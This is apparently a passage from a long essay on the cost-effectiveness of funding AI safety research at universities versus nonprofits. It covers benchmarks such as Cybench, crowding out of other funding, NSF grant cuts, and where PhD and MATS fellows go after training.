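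Cybench stayed informative for less than two years. *Section 3*, an online summary of Claude Mythos Preview's April 2026 safety report, reports that the model and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 both solved every task that Anthropic ran. Anthropic no longer considers the test informative enough about the strongest models. A donor who funds a benchmark will probably need to pay for a replacement fairly soon.

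Anthropic also uses CyberGym, a larger test from the University of California, Berkeley. *CyberGym* (2025) gave agents 1,507 known software flaws to reproduce, and the best combination of agent and model reproduced 22 percent of them. The agents also found 34 previously unreported flaws. Testing a model on the full set cost about $3,000 without extended reasoning, which makes it easy for others to use. The National Science Foundation paid for part of the work, so a useful safety benchmark may not need a donor focused on AI safety.

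Companies also use nonprofits' work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes findings from Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could have morally important interests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 credits the Center for AI Safety with contributing to an evaluation of the models' virology knowledge. Neither contribution seems to have a published cost, so their costs can't be compared with Stanford's.

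The Stanford grant still gives a rough target. For $2.94 million, a donor could fund about 30 years of work by MIT students, or 7.4 years of work by new METR researchers at METR's lowest cost. A nonprofit would have matched Stanford if seven people could have built an equally useful set of tests in about a year. That doesn't seem impossible for an experienced team, especially if the grant paid for more than Cybench.

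Judging research by its adoption also introduces a bias toward tests that others can download and run. A theorem about reasoning has no such users, even if it later proves important. Companies may also adopt work that does some harm. The Cybench paper acknowledges that releasing its code could speed up the development of better hacking agents, but concludes that the benefits to defenders and regulators outweigh this risk. A donor who disagreed would have to count some of Cybench's adoption as harmful.

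### Papers per dollar

To compare institutions, the table below divides papers by spending in three cases. MIRI published ten papers on its technical programs between January 2015 and March 2016. The row for the Center for AI Safety covers only its computing cluster and uses the hardware cost estimated earlier.

| | Papers | Spending | Papers per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety's cluster, 2024 | 77 | $1.3 million | 60 |
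| MIRI, January 2015 to March 2016 | 10 | $2.1 million | 4.7 |
| Stanford grant, counting only Cybench | 1 | $2.9 million | 0.3 |

By this measure, MIRI was about 14 times as productive as the Stanford group. But most of the MIRI papers that reviewers read didn't impress them, while two governments and a frontier company used Stanford's benchmark. If the Stanford team had published a separate paper on each of the four competitions that supplied its tasks, its score would have quadrupled without any extra research.

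The cost figures are also unreliable. The cluster looks extraordinarily productive because other funders paid the researchers who used it. MIRI's figure covers the whole organization, including fundraising, while Stanford's leaves out whatever the university contributed. A paper with three funders can also be counted in full for each of them.

A more careful comparison would include all of the costs, but it might only repeat the difference in price. If everyone published one paper a year, $1 million would fund about ten papers by MIT students and about 2.5 by METR's cheapest researchers, the same fourfold gap as in cost per year. A donor would learn more only by knowing how many papers each person writes and what those papers are worth, and their worth is harder to determine.

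Papers per dollar may be useful for comparing a group with its own past. If a lab's funding doubles and it publishes no more than before, the donor has good reason to ask why. The lab might have spent two years building a benchmark like Cybench.

### Which projects suit which institution

Steven Byrnes, the commenter who advised judging university grants case by case, doubts that either type of institution is better in general. Byrnes's list of safety projects includes some that clearly suit universities and others that would be a terrible fit. The better choice also depends on the researcher, since a professor who already has a lab is well placed to work at a university, while someone without the usual credentials may not be able to get a position there.

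One proposed division of labor has the safety community state the problems and academics solve them. Byrnes responded that mechanistic interpretability (tracing a network's exact computations) had been a well-defined problem for two years, but companies had made much of the progress. The proposer replied that academics had invented SHAP and LIME, two popular methods for explaining a model's predictions. Both examples are correct, which suggests that knowing a problem is well-defined is not enough to decide where a project belongs.

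Incentives probably matter more. Byrnes once tried to find projects that would both advance safety and satisfy a conventional funder. Byrnes found the compromise even worse than others had warned, and came to believe that a few spare hours of blogging did more good than a full-time compromise project would have. This is one person's experience, and Byrnes has since worked at a nonprofit. But Soares gave a similar reason for MIRI's existence. Some of its problems fit awkwardly into academia, and MIRI hoped they would be easy for anyone willing to use unusual methods.

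Cybench was well suited to a university. The paper credits 24 contributors besides the three professors. Some added a single task and one worked on eight, so people with very different amounts of time could help. The professors contributed expertise in machine learning, computer security and law. A nonprofit would have struggled to assemble that group for one project, though it might have needed fewer people.

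| Project | Usually a better fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A benchmark made up of many separate tasks | University lab | Many students can contribute, with advice from several departments |
| Experiments in neuroscience | University lab | The equipment and trained staff are already there |
| An open problem in an established field | University lab | Supervisors know the methods, and reviewers can judge the result |
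| A problem that no academic field recognizes | Independent nonprofit | Researchers don't have to satisfy a thesis committee |
| Testing one new model after another | Independent nonprofit | The work follows companies' schedules and may yield few papers |

These are tendencies, and a particular person can easily outweigh them. A professor with tenure can pursue a problem that no field recognizes, as long as their students' careers don't depend on it. The fourth row also carries the most risk for the donor, because bad work is harder to spot without an established field. Open Philanthropy had this problem with MIRI in 2016.

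Donors can also use one kind of institution to guide research at the other. The Center for AI Safety gave Cybench first prize in SafeBench, its competition for new safety benchmarks. A nonprofit that knows what it wants to measure can offer a prize and leave the method to university groups. But prizes are awarded after the work is done, so they mainly help groups that already have the money to start.

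## Whether the work would have happened anyway

A professor who publishes five safety papers after receiving a grant might have published four of them without it. Counts of papers and citations don't show how much of the work depended on the grant. Economists call it crowding out when a grant replaces money or effort that would have come from elsewhere. This happens at both universities and nonprofits, but it usually reduces the impact of a safety grant more at a university, because the money freed there tends to go to something other than safety.

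### Three questions about one grant

A donor needs to ask whether another funder would have paid, and what the researcher would have studied and where they would have worked without the grant. A grant can change one of these without changing the others. Suppose a donor pays a PhD student to study deception in language models. If the student would otherwise have supported themselves with a teaching post and studied image recognition, the grant changed the research but didn't put the student in graduate school. If the student would have joined a frontier company, the grant also changed the employer, and the company presumably hired someone else.

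Let *p* be the probability that another funder would have paid for the same work. Then:

> **Gain = (1 − p) × (value of the funded work − value of what the researcher would have done instead) + p × (value of what the other funder does with the money it saves)**

"What the researcher would have done instead" includes both the topic they would have worked on and who would have employed them. In the formula for value per dollar, the "share that would not otherwise happen" is the gain divided by the value of the funded work.

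Donors often forget to count what another funder would do with the money they save it. Suppose the funded work is worth 1, the researcher would otherwise do work worth 0.2, and there is a one-half probability that another funder would have paid for the project. If that funder spends the money it saves on something irrelevant to safety, the expected gain is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. If it spends the money on safety work worth 0.8, the expected gain doubles to 0.8. A donor who supports METR a month before another safety donor would have done so mostly frees that donor's money for other safety work. Paying for something the National Science Foundation (NSF) would have supported in effect adds a small amount to the funding of American science in general.

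### Professors and nonprofits, old and new

| | Would another funder have paid? | Would the researcher have studied something else? | Where would the researcher have worked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenured professor | Often, if the topic is mainstream | Yes, unless already committed to safety | The same university |
| New professor | Less often | Quite possibly | A university or a frontier company |
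| Established nonprofit | Often, and usually a safety donor | Not while employed there | Often a frontier company |
| New nonprofit | Perhaps nobody | Depends on the founders | A university, a company or another nonprofit |

A tenured professor will be at the university next year whatever the donor decides, so the grant can change only the topic and the number of students and postdocs. It may not even change the number of students if the department has a fixed number of places. The professor can also apply to federal agencies, companies and general science foundations, which are more likely to fund a familiar topic with a good publication record. NSF partly funded CyberGym, for example. A donor's grant is therefore most useful when a respected professor wants to work on a safety problem that those funders would reject, and least useful when the professor has studied robustness for a decade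 and will continue anyway.

New professors have less other funding than established ones and haven't settled on a long-term research topic. They are also more likely to have a serious offer from a company. A start-up grant could therefore change who funds the new lab, what it studies and whether the professor takes the job. But new professors need publications for tenure, so some would drop an unusual safety topic as soon as the grant ended.

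An established nonprofit's mission largely determines what its staff research. Other donors know the organization, and FAR.AI's $30 million came from several of them. A donor is mainly uncertain about what the staff would otherwise do. Someone who leaves a frontier company's safety team for METR was already doing safety research, so the gain is only the difference in value between the two jobs. The gain is larger when someone leaves a team that makes models more capable, though the company will probably fill the vacancy.

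A new nonprofit's first large grant can decide whether the organization exists, but its founders would still have done some work without it. Steinhardt and Bengio were professors before they founded Transluce and LawZero, and would presumably have done some of the same research in their university groups. A donor should therefore credit the grant only with what the nonprofit adds, such as its engineers.

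### How much safety work universities do unprompted

Funding academics to do safety research achieves little if they already do a great deal of it for their own reasons. The best-known attempt to measure this existing work is *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) by Gavin Leech, then a PhD student. Leech was responding to claims that almost nobody worked on AI safety, such as a 2017 estimate by the careers organization 80,000 Hours that fewer than 100 people did.

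Leech compared people who were explicitly trying to make very advanced AI safe with academics in neighboring fields. This differs from comparing nonprofits with universities, because the first group included the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI as well as MIRI, and perhaps a third of its work took place at universities. Leech kept centers like CHAI out of the academic total.

Leech's argument starts from the size of the group working explicitly on alignment, which was tiny even next to a single academic subfield. Some research that makes systems more capable also makes today's systems safer. Robustness research does both, because a model that noise can reliably break is unsafe and not very useful. Some work on the safety of today's systems will also help to align far more advanced ones. If all of this is right, academics contribute to alignment without intending to. Leech also expected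 their contribution to grow, and perhaps eventually to dwarf that of the explicit group.

To estimate the size of the overlap, Leech used this formula:

> **Relevant share of AI research = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)**

C is the share of AI research on capabilities and S is the share on short-term safety. CS is the fraction of capabilities work that also helps short-term safety, and SL is the fraction of short-term safety work that also helps long-term safety. Multiplying the result by the number of academics working on AI, which Leech put at 84,000 to 103,000, gives the equivalent number of people doing relevant work. Leech then subtracted 80 percent, assuming that an hour of neighboring work achieves a fifth as much as an hour aimed directly at the problem.

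As a made-up example, let C be 90 percent, CS 10 percent and SL 5 percent, and let S be 2 percent, about what ETO found for safety's share of AI research. The relevant share is then 0.0045 + 0.0010, or 0.55 percent. Out of 90,000 academics, that is 495 people, or 99 after the discount. For comparison, Leech counted about 110 AI researchers in a roundup of the explicit group's work in 2019. Academics could therefore contribute about as much to alignment as the explicit group, even though they rarely think about it.

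However, more than four-fifths of the 495 come from capabilities research, so the result depends heavily on the claim that people trying to make AI more powerful are also accidentally making it safer. It also depends on SL, which multiplies everything. Leech acknowledged that if short-term and long-term safety were separate problems, the overlap could be close to zero.

Leech listed academic work that had turned out to matter, including inverse reinforcement learning (inferring what someone wants from what they do) and adversarial training (training a model on attacks against it). A commenter called Buck pointed out that the list had nine items from two decades, while Leech credited the explicit group with two more significant ones in a single recent year. Buck thought that alignment "probably requires really focused attention" and that people trying to do something else would rarely help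 with its core problems. Buck still gave Leech about a 30 percent chance of being roughly right, but guessed that the explicit group did around 70 percent of the work by value. With the made-up percentages above, that would imply a discount of about 90 percent instead of 80.

Other readers had similar doubts. One who worked on medical AI believed that at least 90 percent of research on explaining models' decisions was of very little use for understanding how the models work inside. Another objected that most academic research advances capabilities at least as much as safety, so its side benefits shouldn't count for much. A third, Vojta, thought that not having the right aim might make someone's work only 10 percent less useful, but wouldn't have been too surprised by 98 percent, which would make the 495 academics worth about 10 people.

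Leech later concluded that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound", which seems fair. The formula has too many unknown inputs to give a useful number, but tens of thousands of AI researchers very likely produce some relevant work.

Vojta also concluded that if work without the right aim is worth much less, giving academics the right aim is worth a lot. At Leech's discount, a researcher who moves from a neighboring topic to the problem itself becomes five times as useful, and at a 98 percent discount, 50 times as useful. Paying the same researcher to continue with the neighboring topic gains nothing if the work would have happened anyway. So if the critics of academic research are right, the case is stronger for university grants that change a researcher's topic and weaker for grants that don't.

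### The safety papers without a safety funder

Leech's forecast of academic growth has held up well, at least in the number of papers. The public tracker of conference papers found the full text of 954 safety papers from 2026. Of these, 150 (16 percent) had a verified link to a safety organization or funder on the tracker's list, compared with five of nine in 2019. The number without such a link rose from 4 to 804 in seven years, so most of the field's growth at these conferences came from people the usual safety funders don't appear to have paid.

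Somebody paid for the 804 papers that make up the 84 percent, presumably often a general science agency or a professor's department. The search also covered only the first page and the start of the acknowledgments, so it could miss a fellowship credited in an appendix, and the count of 150 is a minimum.

We also can't tell from the figure what would have happened without the safety funders. Some researchers behind the other 804 papers may have trained in a group that a safety donor supported, or taken up a question that a nonprofit posed. But some of the 150 would have appeared anyway, because an acknowledgment may refer to a few thousand dollars of computing. And if Buck is right, the 150 could contain most of the value.

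The number of papers on each topic is more informative than the total. Many academics now work on interpretability, alignment training and adversarial robustness. Across all eight years, the tracker recorded five papers on model organisms (models deliberately given a fault so that researchers can study it) and two on AI welfare, partly because nonprofits and companies publish such work elsewhere. Even so, a grant to a professor would probably make more difference if it funded one of these neglected topics rather than another paper on adversarial robustness.

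### What winning a grant adds

Economists have studied the causal effect of grants in medical research, where there are good records of both successful and unsuccessful applicants. Comparing the two groups directly would exaggerate the effect, because winners tend to be better scientists. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren, 2011) addresses this problem by using the scores that reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave to applications between 1980 and 2000. Applicants just above the funding cutoff differ little from those just below it, so the money probably explains any difference in what they later publish.

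A standard grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to roughly one more publication over the next five years, an increase of about 7 percent. Jacob and Lefgren attributed this small effect to scientists who narrowly missed out finding money elsewhere. With crowding out on this scale, a winner's list of publications is very weak evidence of what the grant achieved.

Jacob and Lefgren couldn't observe most of the money that rejected applicants got elsewhere, so their result understates the effect of research funding in general. If a rejected scientist wins a foundation grant instead, another scientist doesn't get it, and the papers that person would have written should be counted too. The estimate applies to applicants near the cutoff, not to the best ones. Paper counts also don't measure quality. In 2012, Benavente and colleagues applied a similar method to Chile's national research fund and found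 that grants increased the number of publications but not their quality.

For a safety donor, the biggest limitation is that Jacob and Lefgren didn't set out to measure whether grants change what researchers work on. A computer vision group that turns to alignment because of a grant might publish no more papers than it would have without the grant. By their measure the grant would have failed, even if it did exactly what the donor wanted. Safety donors also support people who may have nowhere else to apply. The 7 percent figure therefore seems most relevant to an established professor with a mainstream topic and several possible funders, and least relevant to a new nonprofit.

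### The price of changing a scientist's topic

Changing what a scientist works on may be expensive, though. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) examines how scientists responded when NIH set aside money for particular topics. Scientists could instead apply for ordinary grants on any subject, so those who responded showed how far they would shift their research for the money. Myers used these choices, and the competition each applicant could expect, to estimate how much money it takes to get a scientist to change direction.

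An abstract of the 2018 working paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put that price at an extra $1 million a year for a shift of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scientists' topics are spread). This meant quadrupling the scientist's funding for what Myers called a qualitatively small difference. A summary of the study by the American Council on Science and Health gives a much lower premium, with awards about 65 percent larger than scientists might have received for continuing their usual work. The two figures seem to measure different things. The scientists who answered a call were probably already doing work close to it, so they needed less persuading.

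A safety donor can expect the same kind of selection. A call for alignment proposals will mostly attract people who were already interested in alignment, and it will change their topics the least.

At four times the price, the MIT student who costs a donor $98,000 a year would cost $391,000, almost exactly as much as METR's cheapest new researcher, and the university would lose its price advantage. With a 65 percent premium, the student would cost $161,000, still well under half of what the METR researcher costs.

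The true premium for getting researchers to change topics is probably lower in AI than in medicine. A biology lab may own equipment and employ technicians that suit only one line of work, whereas a GPU runs a safety experiment as well as any other. New PhD students have no established topic to give up. Leech found that junior academics were more favorable to alignment than senior ones and more likely to want to work on it. The grant meant to move two Princeton students from optimization to alignment cost $62,500 per student-year, though that is only one grant and the students may not switch. Still, a donor who wants researchers to change topics should probably start with students and new professors.

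A grant may change a scientist's focus only temporarily. According to ACSH, the targeted grants raised scientists' publications by 16 to 24 percent, but many of them returned to their primary interests once the award ended. A three-year grant to a professor may therefore buy only three years of safety research. A student who hasn't yet formed other interests may be more likely to stay in the field.

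In Myers's study, however, targeted grants seemed to attract more productive scientists, whose extra output might more than offset the additional cost. We don't know whether calls for AI safety proposals also attract researchers who are more productive than average.

### Less federal money to replace

All of these estimates come from periods when a scientist who lost one grant could often find another. That has become harder in the United States. NSF is a major source of federal support for university computer science, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*, and it now makes far fewer grants.

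| Fiscal year | New NSF awards |
|---|---|
| 2021–24, average | about 11,380 |
| 2025 | about 8,650 |
| 2026, to mid-September | 6,200 |

The average comes from the Association of American Universities (AAU). The 2025 figure was the lowest since 1985, according to *The NSF is on Track for its Worst Year in Generations* (Ross, 2026). The 2026 count comes from *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026). That count leaves out the last two weeks of the fiscal year, but contacts inside the agency had told the tracking group Grant Witness that NSF had effectively finished making grants.

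Part of the fall comes from NSF paying the full amount upfront for many grants that it would once have paid in yearly installments. An agency with $10 million for new five-year grants of $500,000 each can start 100 of them if it pays $100,000 of each in the first year, but only 20 if it pays the full amount at once. NSF has also been paying off the remaining installments on older grants. Ross calculates that although NSF ostensibly spent its entire $8.2 billion in 2025, the budgets of newly awarded projects came to only about $6 billion. This squeeze should ease once NSF has paid off the old commitments, if its budget doesn't shrink.

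The other main cause is that the White House withheld $1 billion of NSF's 2026 budget for a project called Grand Research Challenges (Zhang, 2026, *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF*). By mid-September, NSF had committed $6.3 billion, compared with $8.1 billion at the same point in 2025, though Republicans on the House Science Committee had said in June that its total funding was "very commensurate" with earlier years.

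AI may have suffered less than other fields. NCSES's table *Federal budget authority for General science and basic research* shows research spending by NSF's computing directorate falling 6 percent, from $910 million in 2024 to $852 million in 2025. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, found that the six traditional directorates, including computing, lost 16 percent between 2024 and 2026 even though Congress kept the research account level. But the withheld $1 billion is partly for AI, according to Wen Lele (2026), in *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少*, a Chinese summary of a *Nature* report. The social science directorate had made only 84 new awards by August, about 11 percent of its usual number, and AI was one of the few subjects it still supported. NSF is also starting a program, X-Labs, that will pay $10 million to $50 million a year per team, though a professor with three students is unlikely to win one of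 those contracts.

With less federal money available, a private grant is less likely to replace it. How much less likely depends on the professor's chance of winning a federal grant. If success rates fell in line with the 46 percent drop in awards, a professor who had an 80 percent chance would now have a 43 percent chance. The share of the work that NSF would not have paid for would rise from 20 to 57 percent, making a donor's grant almost three times as valuable on this count. For a professor who had only a 25 percent chance, the share would rise from 75 to 87 percent, which makes little difference. So the cuts most increase the value of grants to successful, established professors, for whom crowding out used to be worst. However, strong applicants' success rates may have fallen less than this assumes.

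Universities may also be slower to step in. Joshua Rosenbloom, an economist at Iowa State University, told Zhang that researchers find it harder to justify spending their reserves when they can't tell whether a cut is temporary. NSF's 2027 budget is uncertain. The administration has asked for $4 billion, enough for 2,900 competitive awards compared with 7,400 in 2025, according to the American Institute of Physics. But Congress rejected a similar request for 2026 and provided $8.75 billion.

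A professor who has lost a federal grant has a strong incentive to relabel the same project as AI safety. A safety donor's money would then keep the lab going when no other funder would have, but the research would be no more relevant to safety than before. As federal money shrinks, donors can worry less about who else would have paid and should check more carefully whether the topic has changed.

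### A cheap grant that mostly replaces other money

This example rounds the earlier prices to $100,000 a year for a student and $400,000 a year for a researcher at a nonprofit. As in the imaginary grants at the start, a student's year is worth half as much as a researcher's, and the donor has $1.2 million. The rest of the numbers are invented.

The professor already works on a suitable safety topic. Without this donor's money, NSF would have paid for eight of the twelve student-years. Teaching posts would have supported the students for the other four, on a topic half as relevant. NSF spends the money it saves on computer science that is a twentieth as relevant to this donor as the professor's work. At the nonprofit, another safety donor would have paid for one of the three researcher-years, and now spends that money on work 80 percent as good. For the other two years, the researcher would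 have done safety work at a frontier company, which would have been 40 percent as valuable as the work at the nonprofit.

| | University lab | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher-years paid for | 12 | 3 |
| Value if none of it would have happened anyway | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Years another funder would have paid for | 8 | 1 |
| Gain from the remaining years | 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 |
| Gain from the money other funders save | 8 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.2 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 |
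| **Total gain** | **1.2** | **2.0** |
| **Cost per unit of gain** | **$1.0 million** | **$0.6 million** |

The university lab appears twice as cost-effective as the nonprofit before adjusting for work that would have happened anyway, but 40 percent less cost-effective after the adjustment. Both grants displace some other funding, but the nonprofit grant keeps most of its benefit because the money it frees stays in AI safety.

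It wouldn't take much to reverse the result. If NSF would have paid for 46 percent fewer student-years, in line with its awards, the lab's gain would rise to about 2.0 and match the nonprofit's. If there were also no teaching posts, and those students would have done no research, the gain would be almost 4. The lab would also be slightly ahead, at 2.2, if the students in the teaching posts would have worked on something irrelevant to safety instead of something half as relevant.

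The donor can also change the grant. Before committing, the donor could ask the professor which other applications are pending and what each student would do if they all failed, or make the grant conditional on NSF rejecting the application. In this example, the donor could fund just the four student-years that NSF would not have covered. That would cost $400,000 and produce a gain of 1.0, which is cheaper per unit than the nonprofit, and leave $800,000 to spend elsewhere.

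## Training: what students do after the grant ends

The Center for AI Safety's baseline for a PhD student excludes everything after graduation, so it omits the main purpose of a PhD, which is to prepare the student for later research. In the formula for value per dollar, training benefits (also called training spillover) come only from research done after the grant ends. They exclude a paper from the student's fourth year, which is already counted as research produced under the grant, and any later paper the student would have written without the grant.

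A PhD program can change a student's career by teaching them to do research or by getting them interested in safety. It also gives them a credential and useful contacts, which may be worth a lot to the graduate but little to the field if they only help the graduate get a job that another good applicant would have taken.

### Where one center's students went

CHAI, the Berkeley center, has trained safety researchers since 2016 and publishes where they work. CHAI's website lists 15 former PhD students:

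| Current job | Former students |
|---|---|
| Professor | 3 |
| Safety nonprofit | 5 |
| AI developer (Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Meta) | 5 |
| Other company | 2 |

Not all 15 former students do safety research. Two of the three professors work mainly on robots that interact safely with people, which a donor worried about advanced AI might value much less. Two of the five at nonprofits work in research management and community building. Only two of the five at AI developers say they work on a safety team. On the other hand, Adam Gleave, who founded FAR.AI, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, run organizations that employ other researchers.

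A graduate's first job can be a poor guide to their later career. *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) and *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) together list nine new PhDs over about two and a half years. Five went to universities, two as professors and three as postdocs. Two of the three postdocs have since left, one for a company and the other for FAR.AI. An earlier CHAI graduate moved the other way, working at the self-driving car company Waymo before becoming a professor at Princeton.

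A donor can't predict outcomes elsewhere from fifteen people at one of the world's best computer science departments. The list also omits at least one graduate, Andrea Bajcsy, who became a professor at Carnegie Mellon. Many of these students would have had successful careers without CHAI, though perhaps not in safety.

The Open Phil AI Fellowship, which supported PhD students from 2018, would be a useful second case, but there doesn't seem to be a public count of where its fellows went. Open Philanthropy gave fellows a broad mandate to work out which research was most valuable, so it was investing more in people than in particular projects. Gleave was both a fellow and a CHAI student in 2022, so a donor who supported both programs should count FAR.AI only once.

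### Ten more years

How much could a graduate's later work add to the value of the grant? The average of 0.67 scientists per PhD graduate in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* combines the chances of becoming a scientist (worth 1), a professor (10) or an engineer (0.1). Suppose the graduate works for ten more years with the same ability and on the same topic as in the baseline, at full productivity, and never leaves. With the model's 20 percent discount, this gives:

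> **Later QARYs = 0.67 × 10 × 10 × (0.8⁵ + 0.8⁶ + … + 0.8¹⁴) ≈ 67 × 1.46 ≈ 98**

That is 11 times the 8.7 QARYs from the PhD itself, even though the discount removes 85 percent of the later work's value. Extending the career beyond ten years would add only about 12 more QARYs.

The donor can't take credit for all 98, because some graduates would have become safety researchers anyway. The donor's credit is the share of the later research that would not have happened without the grant. If one of three funded students is in the field only because of the grant, that share is about a third.

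A third is also roughly what the student needs to match the scientist. The scientist grant yields 168 QARYs per $1 million, so a $250,000 student grant has to yield 42. The PhD provides 8.7 of them and training must provide the other 33, which is 34 percent of 98. Less favorable assumptions raise the required credit:

| Assumption | Later QARYs | Credit needed to match the scientist |
|---|---|---|
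| Ten years, and nobody leaves | 98 | 34% |
| 10 percent of graduates leave the field each year | 75 | 44% |
| Half of graduates never work on safety | 49 | 68% |
| Research stops mattering 5 years after graduation | 74 | 45% |
| Research stops mattering 2 years after graduation | 40 | 84% |
| Research stops mattering 1 year after graduation | 22 | Over 100% |

The last three rows represent the arrival of AI so advanced that further human research adds nothing. They may double-count short timelines, because the 20 percent discount already partly reflects urgency.

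The credit needed is higher at real prices. A student at the University of Alabama at Birmingham needs a credit of 52 percent to match METR's cheapest new researcher, and a student at MIT needs 97 percent. So at the more expensive universities, training can make up the difference only if almost none of the students would have entered the field otherwise, or if they turn out much better than the model's average.

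CHAI's 15 graduates did turn out better. Under a strict count, only one professor, two researchers on company safety teams and three people at nonprofits do relevant research. At the model's weights, those six are worth 15 scientists, so the average per graduate is 1.0 instead of 0.67. The MIT student would then need 65 percent credit. If all three professors and everyone at an AI developer also count, the average rises to 2.5 and the required credit falls to 26 percent.

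In the strict count, though, the one professor accounts for ten of the 15 units. If that person had chosen a different career, the average would be about a third of a scientist. A donor funding two or three students should expect the training benefit to be either very large or rather small, and can't easily tell which in advance.

### The scientist may stay too

The calculation so far counts later research only by the student, but a scientist who spends a year on trojans might also keep working on them. Ten more years would add 357 QARYs before any adjustment for credit. If a donor claims 10 percent of those, the donor must claim 52 percent of the student's later research for the two grants to be equally cost-effective at the model's prices. If the donor claims the same share for both, funding the student is always less cost-effective, because each dollar spent on the scientist also buys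 more later research.

Giving the scientist as much credit as the student is probably too generous. Established medical researchers often returned to their main interests when targeted grants ended, and an experienced scientist learns less from a year's funding than a student learns from a PhD. But a donor who credits the student with a change of direction should ask whether the scientist also changed direction.

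### Krueger's case for academia

David Krueger took up a faculty job at Cambridge in 2021 and explained the choice in a forum post, *AI x-risk reduction* (Krueger, 2021). The post compares universities with companies, but much of the comparison also applies to nonprofits. His main argument was that a professor could produce about ten new researchers in five years through mentorship, while someone in industry could produce about three. If some of those ten became professors themselves, he argued, the field would grow exponentially.

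The growth depends on how many graduates become professors, since the others train fewer people. At CHAI's rate of three in 15, ten graduates would include two future professors. At one in 20, they would include half a professor on average, and the number of professors would barely keep up with retirements. The figure of ten graduates may also be optimistic. In 2022, CHAI had nine faculty investigators and about 25 PhD students, fewer than three per investigator. However, the faculty may have had other students outside CHAI, and Krueger may have been counting people other than PhD graduates.

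Krueger also had personal reasons, such as having more ideas than one person could pursue and not liking to code. These matter to a donor because someone like this would probably accomplish more as a supervisor than as an employee. Krueger thought that for most people, influencing others could easily matter more than their own research, but that someone with a clear research agenda and good reason to believe it would reduce risk might do better to pursue it directly.

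One commenter expected good research to expand the field more than mentorship would, because it gives other people new problems to work on. Students could get mentorship from ordinary PhD programs. The commenter also thought that research would go faster in industry and that early research was worth more than later research. If that is right, a donor could fund a nonprofit to open up new problems and let universities train people with other funding. But this plan needs professors willing to supervise work on those problems, and they are probably hardest to find when a problem is new.

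Another commenter said that most of the important work on language models seemed to come from companies, so a professor in that field might have little direct impact and matter only through students who left for industry. Krueger suggested working with companies or seeking government money, and was more optimistic than most people about learning from small models.

A third person pointed out that jobs at top universities are extremely hard to get. Someone replied that candidates who don't get one can usually still become research scientists, after losing perhaps two years to a postdoc. For a donor, this means the value of funding training depends less on whether students become professors.

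### Is five years too long?

Krueger's main reservation about academic jobs was how soon advanced AI would arrive. To Krueger, an academic job looked like a clear win if advanced AI was at least 5 to 10 years away. A commenter asked whether the threshold for someone just starting a PhD would be more like 10 to 15 years, and Krueger agreed.

In a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields, the median respondent put a 25 percent chance on artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030 and a 50 percent chance by 2033. The organizers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy. By Krueger's standard, the seven years until 2033 are enough to justify taking a faculty job but not starting a PhD.

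A student who starts in autumn 2027 and takes five years will graduate in 2032. Interpolating linearly between the two medians gives a 42 percent chance that AGI arrives before then. PhDs at CHAI have taken between four and seven years, so some students would finish later. The definition of AGI also includes physical work such as construction, and several respondents said they gave later dates because of this. AI that can do most research should therefore arrive sooner than their answers suggest.

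There are reasons to discount the forecast. The respondents already take these risks seriously, and their dates for a 50 percent chance still ranged from 2027 to 2045. Trained people may also remain valuable when AI can do their jobs. Someone may still have to judge whether the AI's safety research is any good, and experienced people could matter most then.

Students also do research during the degree, and they can start work elsewhere before finishing it. After working at Redwood Research, Lawrence Chan worked at METR while still pursuing a PhD at Berkeley. The objection to a five-year degree is stronger for a donor who is relying on the student's later career to justify the grant than for one who wants the research done along the way.

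Funding students late in their PhDs avoids much of the delay. Someone who started in 2024 could graduate in 2029, and the median respondent put the chance of AGI by then below 25 percent. Rohin Shah began a PhD on writing programs automatically, became convinced that AI safety was important, moved to CHAI in the fourth year, and now works on safety at Google DeepMind. A donor who had paid only for Shah's last years would have missed little safety research. But some fourth-year students are unwilling to change topics, and some supervisors won't allow it.

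### Three months instead of five years

The alternative to a long degree is a short fellowship like MATS, which pairs about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. According to MATS, each fellow in the next cohort will get a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 for computing, plus housing, food and travel.

The cost of adding one participant to MATS has risen quickly. The program estimated it at $22,400 in winter 2023–24 and $24,400 in summer 2024. By summer 2025, it was $35,000, according to Ryan Kidd, the program's co-executive director. The current stipend and computing alone come to $43,200, so the table uses an assumed total of $60,000.

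| | PhD at MIT | MATS fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About five years | About three months, with a possible extension |
| Cost to donor | $489,000 | $60,000 (assumed) |
| Research during the program | Several years | Usually one project |
| Share of alumni working in safety | 8 to 11 of CHAI's 15 | 75% of pre-2026 alumni |

The range for CHAI depends on whether robot safety and the social effects of recommendation algorithms count as AI safety. Its graduates have also had longer to leave the field than most MATS alumni.

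Results are similar at other fellowships. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected 647 profiles of current and former fellows from nine programs and found that about 80 percent of alumni still worked in AI safety, mostly at nonprofits. Clay judged by eye who counted as working in AI safety, and the data cover only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn. Several of the programs train people for policy or journalism instead of technical research. About 11 percent went on to another fellowship, so one program isn't always enough, though at MATS the figure was 7 percent.

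None of these percentages measures the programs' effect. About 2,200 people applied for 120 places in the summer 2026 MATS cohort, and people who can win a place might well find a safety job without the program. PhD fellowships can be just as selective. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) reports 14 winners from 240 applicants.

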